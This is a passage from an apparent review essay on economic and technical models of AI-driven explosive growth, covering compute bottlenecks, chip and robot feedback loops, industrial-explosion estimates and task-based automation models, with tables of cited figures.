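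Eth and Davidson regard training time as one of the two major obstacles to a software explosion, but they see plausible ways around it. Companies can fine-tune an existing model in much less time than it takes to train a new one, and AI might find ways to make training faster. Ord accepts that some improvement loops are very short. For example, an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, in seconds. But he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same, and he also expects a limit to how short training can get.

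Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI took over the work and generation times fell. It would then settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and eventually level off as AI approached some limit. His objection is therefore strong against a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it does little to rule out a rapid takeoff. He notes that AI research running at only ten times its human speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

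Ord's results also mean that a takeoff is harder to recognise from data. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the month after, and so on would never become infinite, even though it would look as if a singularity were coming. Ord shows that no stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity unless we assume a particular form for the growth equation, though returns above 1 are still some evidence for one.

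### Computing power for experiments

Eth and Davidson's other major obstacle is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a shortage of chips for these tests in a longer list of shortages that could weaken the loop, along with shortages of human labour and of computing power for running and training AI.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, and examine how the loop behaves when the stock of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for the lack of additional chips, and an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how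 many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

They tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies were using far more computing power per employee. On a simple reading, the companies were replacing labour with chips, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

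Whitfill and Wu also made an estimate that counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, experiments of nearly the same size need more chips, so their price had risen faster than wages. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

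The data are too weak to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The figures for computing power used in research are mostly guesses. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, never changed.

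Davidson had already answered Epoch AI's earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, if labour and chips have equal weight in research, this elasticity would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Other economic estimates put the limit between 2 and 100 times. He thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible, because that many superintelligent researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software.

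He also doubts that figures from factories apply. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

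The argument most relevant to Whitfill and Wu's paper is about experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Research labour and experiments would then both grow in proportion to A, and the exponent would again be 1+λ−β, even if labour and experiments could not replace each other. The low estimate excludes this effect because it counts only experiments close in size to the largest models. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because they improve the largest models just as much.

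Davidson replies that researchers might learn what they need from much smaller experiments. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a lot over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

 

But research staffs grew over those years and may have made up for the loss, so the record does not settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu cannot test it with their data because they hold the number of experiments constant. Much depends on whether ideas that work on small models also work on large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson calls this a key crux of the debate. If such ideas do work on large models, a fixed stock of chips could support a great deal of research.

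Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but a great deal once AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Chips and the wider economy

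If software alone is not enough, AI could also help design better chips and, with robots, make more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a feedback loop for each. The percentages below are their judgements of how likely it is that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
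|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and the use of trained models | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and produce enough chips | 65% | a further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories and mines, using robots | Years to build new factories | 80% | a further 10^5-fold, or more with solar power from space |

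The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. The same authors give software and chip technology together a 75 percent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90 percent chance. But a takeoff that had to wait for new factories would give people much more warning than one that happened inside existing data centres.

They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip designers rely more on knowledge passed from master to apprentice and must test their work in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots. Automated robot design would therefore help mainly with the last and slowest loop.

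*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also considers the rest of the economy. In its model, discoveries in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the software loop doesn't have to be strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

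Ord's point about generation times also applies to this singularity, especially where the feedback depends on factories and company budgets, which take longer to change than software. The six years are also counted from the day AI does all software research, so they do not show how soon a takeoff would begin.

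## The case that robots building robots would multiply the economy

The chip-production loop is one case of a broader argument. If machines could do all physical work, factories and robots could make more factories and robots, and output could multiply without any new inventions. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

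### Workers as a manufactured good

A bakery with one baker and two ovens gains little from a third oven. Whole economies have the same problem, because firms can build machines but not the people to run them. If a robot could do the baker's job, firms could build more robots along with more ovens.

Suppose each unit of capital, meaning machines, buildings and robots, produces A units of output a year. (In the equation for AI research, A stood for software efficiency.) People reinvest a share s of the output and consume the rest, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at the rate

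g = s · A − δ

If people reinvest three-quarters of output, and each year a unit of capital produces one unit of output and 5 percent of capital wears out, then the growth rate is 0.75 × 1 − 0.05, or 70 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in about a year.

The formula also applies to an economy without robots, but in that case A falls as machines outnumber the people available to run them. With the fixed workforce in this table, doubling capital raises output by 26 percent, as in a standard textbook model.

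| Capital (start = 1) | Output per unit of capital, fixed workforce | Growth rate, fixed workforce | Growth rate, robot workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 42% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 11% | 70% |
| 58 | 0.07 | 0% | 70% |

With a fixed workforce, growth stops once capital reaches 58 times its starting level, because all investment then goes to replacing what wears out. After that, only better technology can raise output. Robots would keep growth from stopping this way, because the workforce would double whenever the rest of the capital did.

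The starting numbers are generous, though. Figures in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, imply that in 2022 American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its physical capital. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With A at 0.48, s at 0.2 and the same rate of wear, the economy grows by under 5 percent a year and takes 15 years to double, no matter how many robots it can build. If people reinvested three-quarters of output instead, growth would be 31 percent a year, which is just about explosive. So robots make very fast growth possible, but only with an enormous shift from consumption to investment.

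Robin Hanson described such a shift in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). In the slow growth we are used to, people's preference for having things sooner limits the returns on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits how much people invest. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment up, because a country or company that consumed its output would soon fall behind one that used it to build more factories.

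### Hanson's growth modes

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries, so Hanson also had to explain why they hadn't already caused explosive growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and the machines as a rising sea. As the sea rises, machines replace people at the newly flooded tasks, but they also complement people whose tasks are still on dry land, making their work more valuable. When factories began mass-producing cars, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more.

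So far the gains have outweighed the losses. Hanson thinks this could reverse if machines reached a point where a small further improvement would let them take over a huge number of tasks. He expected such a point if the cheapest intelligent machines were copies of human brains running on computers, since their abilities would be close to people's on most tasks. Today's language models aren't copies of brains, so there is less reason to expect one.

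Once machines did most mental work, firms could produce new workers much faster than parents and schools can. Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of these machine workers would also fall as quickly as the cost of computing. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson had already built a simple growth model in which machines go from complementing human labor to substituting for it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent.

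Hanson also argues from history that growth could be even faster. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. Industrial economies double about every 15 years. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry multiplied it by about 60. Hanson says that if another change of this size happens, the economy will double in between a week and a month, but his multipliers give between three weeks and three months.

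Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, especially when predicting the timing of the next one. Hanson calculates from the number of doublings in earlier eras that a jump is either already overdue or due by around 2075. In 1998 he had estimated around 2150.

He also gives a reason to doubt the robot claim. Because each sector is a small part of the economy, improving one can't speed up overall growth much. He argues that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which is less than 10 percent of American output, whereas wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries. By this reasoning, automated robot design would transform growth only if the robots replaced labour nearly everywhere.

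### Growth rates from input-output tables

The reinvestment formula treats everything an economy makes as one good. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder works out the growth rate industry by industry, using a method that von Neumann devised. The US government publishes input-output tables showing what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of steel. Binder adds how much equipment each of 398 industries needs and how fast it wears out. If every product goes back into production, then

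x = Mx + Wx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. M gives the materials and services that industries use up, W the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed to produce a given output. The maximum growth rate is the g at which some mix of outputs makes the two sides equal. If there were only one industry, g would be A − δ, which is what the reinvestment formula gives when everything is reinvested.

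Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology. He prices a robot body at $30,000. A robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He then adds obstacles one at a time, so each row of the table includes the obstacles in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run around the clock |
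|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A doubling time of about a year is therefore the physical limit for an economy that reinvests everything. Consumption slows growth far more than the cost of robots does. Binder's summary article describes a somewhat faster case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

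Energy is the most serious material limit. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels and batteries, or with nuclear plants, the doubling time would be about a year and a half, ignoring construction delays and consumption.

An economy can't start growing at the maximum rate straight away, because it first has to change what it produces. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of American output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change without letting anyone's consumption fall. In the model, machinery output doubles within months. Energy, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again.

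These results depend on today's production methods, which firms chose when labour was expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder lets an automated economy do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and go back to older methods that use more labour. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers might suit such an economy better than a modern one with five, because the old mill needs less machinery per ton of steel. Changes like these cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

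The fourth part allows better technology, but only for energy. Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of twenty-five, using some technology that nobody has yet produced at scale. He finds that it could double every few weeks, even counting the factories that make it. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he leaves open whether vehicles, robots and chips could. (A fifth part is about which robots to build.)

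One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that extra factories could make up for long delays. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. The plausible range for the computing power needed to replace a worker covers four orders of magnitude, but his pessimistic case raises his estimate only tenfold. In that case the economy still doubles in about two years if plants run as they do now.

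Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In Binder's fastest case, most of the buyers are other factories. This is physically possible, but it would happen only if the factories' owners kept wanting more factories, which the tables can't establish. Someone replied that an arms race might give them a reason.

### Three stages, after an intelligence explosion

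Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It would use phones or other sensors to watch each person's work and give advice on the spot, and it would also plan for whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined twelvefold increase to tenfold. According to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could happen within a few years.

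Tenfold seems too high for people working with existing equipment. Doubling the number of workers doesn't double output if they have to share the same machines. Binder's figures also suggest a smaller gain from better management. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

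In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and networks of factories can together reproduce everything in them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time from the output of existing factories and, separately, from how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. Both methods give about a year, which fits Binder's result, though their appendix ends with the vaguer "on the order of a few years". The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines so small that they might double in number in days or weeks.

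Forethought expects all this to begin after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly, much as it expects chip production to be the last and slowest of the three AI loops. Physical tasks are more varied than the tasks in AI research, and robot technology seems to improve more slowly than AI software. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies, whereas millions of robots would take years to build even if the first one were perfect. If this is right, the intelligence explosion would already have started by the time robot factories could reproduce themselves, so such factories would be a very late sign of takeoff.

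In Epoch AI's 2025 essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett expect wide automation to come before AI takes over research, and to bring most of AI's value. Binder's calculation gives them some support, since it yields yearly doubling without any research. But it starts from the day automation is complete, so it can't show whether AI would take over research or the rest of the economy first.

### Robot production today

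In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that robot production doubles about every three years on average. This average combines very different trends.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
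| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The figure for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would soar. Denain and Rivière looked at how production responded to earlier shocks, including the Second World War, when annual growth in American fighter output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar boost would cut the doubling time for robot arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months. But new factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

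The scarcest parts of a humanoid are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million reducers a year of the type used in load-bearing joints, and a humanoid needs six of them. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. That is still some 30 times the 2025 output, and reducers are much easier to make than chips. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

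These figures don't refute Binder. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots building robots because that would matter only after many capable robots were at work. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year, which he considers broadly comparable. The figures do show that the loop would start slowly and that booming robot sales are poor evidence that it has started, since people can keep doubling production for years without robots replacing them in the factories.

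### Doing without people

It is much less clear how soon robots could take over the whole supply chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra means that AI systems could keep their mines, power plants, chip factories and robots running, and go on expanding, even if everyone died. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

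Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. Cotra thinks the limit is mostly the AI, and that AI trained on a wide range of physical tasks could learn unfamiliar ones by trial and error. Lee thinks no existing robot hand comes close to the human hand. Binder agrees with Cotra, and points out that amputees farm and weld with simple split-hook prostheses.

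That is a good answer about dexterity, but Lee also asks how long a robot lasts and how much it costs to repair. A humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, however clever it is. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to him about to be everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot and its robots worked, but they still aren't everywhere.

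Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories might take decades, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable.

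Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with people still doing the rest. For example, somebody would have to be at a particular mine in Chile to do what the robots there couldn't. This is a strong objection to the idea that machines could soon do without people, but a weaker objection to rapid growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. He assumes they would have the right skills and would go where the work was. Lee also expects firms to scale up production with people filling the gaps. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while AI still depended on millions of people.

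Cotra would like someone to count how many people AI production still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. A steady fall in this number would be much better evidence that the loop is closing than the number of robots sold.

### Exponential or singular

With fixed technology, robots building robots would produce exponential growth. The growth rate, s · A − δ, does not rise as the economy gets larger, so the doubling time stays the same, or lengthens as ores and fuels get harder to extract. Doubling every year would multiply output about a thousandfold in a decade, but it would not lead to a singularity.

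A singularity would require robots to become easier to make as their number grew. This is likely for a while, since most products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Forethought estimates from the records of other industries that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, the three after that nine months, and infinitely many would fit into six years.

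The physical limits would come first. By the sixteenth doubling, a little under six years in, each doubling would take 11 days. That is close to the fastest rates anyone has defended, such as Binder's for solar power. It is also close to the rates at which rats and fruit flies multiply, which Forethought uses as rough guides to how fast complex machines could reproduce. Sunlight would run short too. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the solar energy reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, only 30 doublings from the 100,000 or so built so far.

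So the most likely form of an industrial explosion is fast exponential growth, perhaps after a few years in which the growth rate rises before leveling off. Even that might look modest at first. In one of Binder's middle cases, plants run around the clock, people reinvest half of output and new capital takes six months to build. Energy output then doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later, which means it grows by about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. For the first four years after machines had taken over all the work, growth in energy output would therefore average less than the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive.

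## The case that automation raises growth without a takeoff

Binder's economy doubles every year or so because machines do all the work. If machines did nearly all the work, growth could be much slower, because the tasks people still did could hold back everything else. Some economists expect these bottlenecks to last for decades, with AI making people richer without causing explosive growth.

### How the slowest tasks set the pace

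Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. In their model, total output Y combines a fixed range of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest. If Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then with equally important tasks

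Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, total output remains limited even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts. A restaurant whose kitchen can cook any number of meals can still serve only as many tables as its waiters can handle.

For example, when σ is 0.5, output in the equation behaves like the average speed of a journey with equal legs. Suppose machines make half the tasks free and unlimited. This is like covering half the legs in no time, so the journey takes half as long and output doubles. If the workers who used to do those tasks move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and output rises to four times its original level.

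More generally, if machines make a share m of the tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−m))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay in their original tasks, and (1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ)) if they spread out over the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
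| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100. Automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by 100 again, as does automating the next 0.9 percent. The gain from partial automation can therefore be very large, but it stays finite until every task is automated.

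A finite gain can still come quickly. A hundredfold rise over a century means average growth of 4.7 percent a year, while the same rise over 15 years means 36 percent, which counts as explosive. So the model rules out a singularity while people still do some essential tasks, but it allows a rapid takeoff if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

Two imaginary economies show how much this matters. In both, σ is 0.5, machines are free, workers can move between tasks, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year. People's share of the tasks shrinks but never reaches zero, and growth stays at 2 percent forever. In the second, machines take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year. Growth reaches 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90, and output becomes infinite in year 100.

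Aghion and colleagues model a version of the first economy in which firms must save to buy machines. Growth is again steady, even though the economy approaches full automation. The owners of machines end up with about a third of income and workers with the rest, because the few tasks that people still do are both essential and expensive.

### Baumol's cost disease

That last result is an example of Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that when productivity grows quickly in one part of the economy, that part often shrinks as a share of the total. Its products become cheap, people don't want proportionately more of them, and spending shifts to whatever is still slow and costly to produce. American farming's share of the economy shrank this way after machines took over the work.

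Aghion and colleagues also have a historical reason for setting the elasticity below 1. In an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, the elasticity is exactly 1, and growth rises as machines take over more tasks. If better technology alone would raise output per person by 1 percent a year, growth would be 1.5 percent with a third of the tasks automated and 3 percent with two-thirds. Automation continued throughout the twentieth century, but American growth did not rise like that. An elasticity below 1 can explain the steady growth, but so could people inventing new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested.

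### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. No record existed of which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry they studied, all of which people could in principle do. The tool then estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each task, a measurement they call "heroic".

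By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, while average income grew by around 2 percent a year. If these figures are roughly right, an economy can automate four-fifths of its tasks without a takeoff, so widespread but partial automation is weak evidence that one is near.

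Jones and Tonetti find that replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving while people hardly improve. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital), because better machines on a fixed set of tasks would soon have added little.

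These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They also depend on the elasticity between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and treat such figures as upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks. Davidson's objection to using factory figures for AI research also applies to these estimates, because they come from much smaller changes than AI might bring.

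Computers provide a test over a much larger range. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. The model predicts a decline, because the price of computing falls faster than its use grows. But if computers had done only the tasks they did in 2000, an elasticity of 0.3 would probably have pushed their share close to zero. It fell by less than a third, so on this model they must have taken over many new tasks.

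### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use the same equation to estimate how much AI could raise output if it became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3.

For all cognitive work, assumed to be half of labour income or a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. It would more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

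The low figure looks too pessimistic because it is based on half the workforce being idle. If those workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50 percent. The low figure also excludes any discoveries the AI might make, which Jones and Tonetti consider next.

### Two projections

In their full model, output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas make machines better. Firms then automate more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop with two sets of numbers, one based on the assumption that AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and the other on the assumption that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. They also consider three possibilities for the last few tasks.

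| | AI continues the past | Every industry becomes like computing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |
| If people's share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | growth slowly heads for 19% a year | infinite income by about 2060 |
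| If machines take over every task | infinite income, but the path looks the same for about 75 years | infinite income by about 2060 |

In the first column, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. All three possibilities look identical for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from the statistics whether an explosion was coming. Change is much faster in the second column, but the explosion still takes about 40 years. Newer projections in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) raise growth in that column to 13 percent by 2040. Jones sums up his view by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

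The dates in the second column are not forecasts, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its actual trend. This higher rate comes from assuming that the whole economy had become like the computer industry by then.

When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, a single number, Φ, determines whether growth explodes. It measures how strongly the whole loop feeds back on itself, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti give this approximation:

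Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) / 3%, or about 1. The paper's exact figure is 0.95. For computers, the automation rate is about 4% and Φ is about 2.

The private business figure for Φ is too close to 1 to show whether the economy is on the explosive side. By the approximate formula, Φ would reach 1 if the automation rate were 1.75 percent instead of 1.7, or if the elasticity were 0.32 instead of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti did find the economy to be on the explosive side in the January version of their paper, but their projections for the next few decades were similar. The January version projected that people would be 19 percent richer in 2060 than on the constant path, compared with 13 percent in the March version, where Φ is below 1. A slow start therefore depends mainly on automation starting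 at its historical pace and speeding up only gradually, and doesn't require Φ to be below 1.

### Adoption and experience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect slow change, which doesn't depend on a low elasticity. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the changes to organisations and laws needed to benefit from them. They expect the later stages to take decades, however fast invention goes.

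New technologies take time to have their full effect, partly because they rarely fit into the old way of working. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and regulators also have good reason to move slowly after safety failures. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Developers also need real-world experience that they cannot get in a laboratory. Self-driving car companies had to put their cars on ordinary roads, learn from their mistakes and expand gradually. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars competed in a 2005 race run by DARPA, an American military research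 agency.

This is strong evidence about hospitals and roads but weaker evidence about AI research. An AI company can use its own new model the day it is finished, without waiting for a regulator or for customers to reorganise. So, as Yudkowsky argued, slow adoption elsewhere need not hold back an intelligence explosion, though a shortage of chips might. AI might also shorten some of the later delays, such as by writing the software that connects it to hospital records, but it could do much less to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

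### Whether the last tasks would last

In the task model, people's place in the economy is protected only if machines cannot do some essential tasks. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, points out that this protection disappears if machines eventually do everything better than people. The scientists he heard at a conference on the subject disagreed about when this would happen, but few doubted that it would. Francois thinks the one kind of work left for people would be deciding what the machines should aim for and checking what they have done. People would have to keep doing this work because their values change. But it would limit growth only if production had to wait for it. Otherwise, output could double several times while people were still deciding on goals.

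Some critics think machines could take over the last tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some work for several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that Jones and Tonetti were wrong to extrapolate from the history of special-purpose machines. A combine harvester cannot learn to drive a lorry, but what an AI system learns from one task increasingly helps it with others. Their industry data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have had much effect. Once no essential task needs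 people, the elasticity no longer ties growth to human labour, though other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

This is a reasonable objection to the extrapolation, but 2030 looks much too early to automate physical work. Even if robots were skilled enough by then, the few million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière project would be a tiny number compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion.

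Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises how Jones and Tonetti's model represents innovation. The model has one common stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines at every task they can do. In reality, companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold back production, because solving those would earn the most. Jones accepts that these weak links earn high returns. The model includes part of this incentive, since rising wages make firms switch to machines sooner, but it doesn't let researchers concentrate on the bottlenecks. Concentrating research there would probably remove the last bottlenecks faster, though some problems can't be solved quickly however much money is spent on them.

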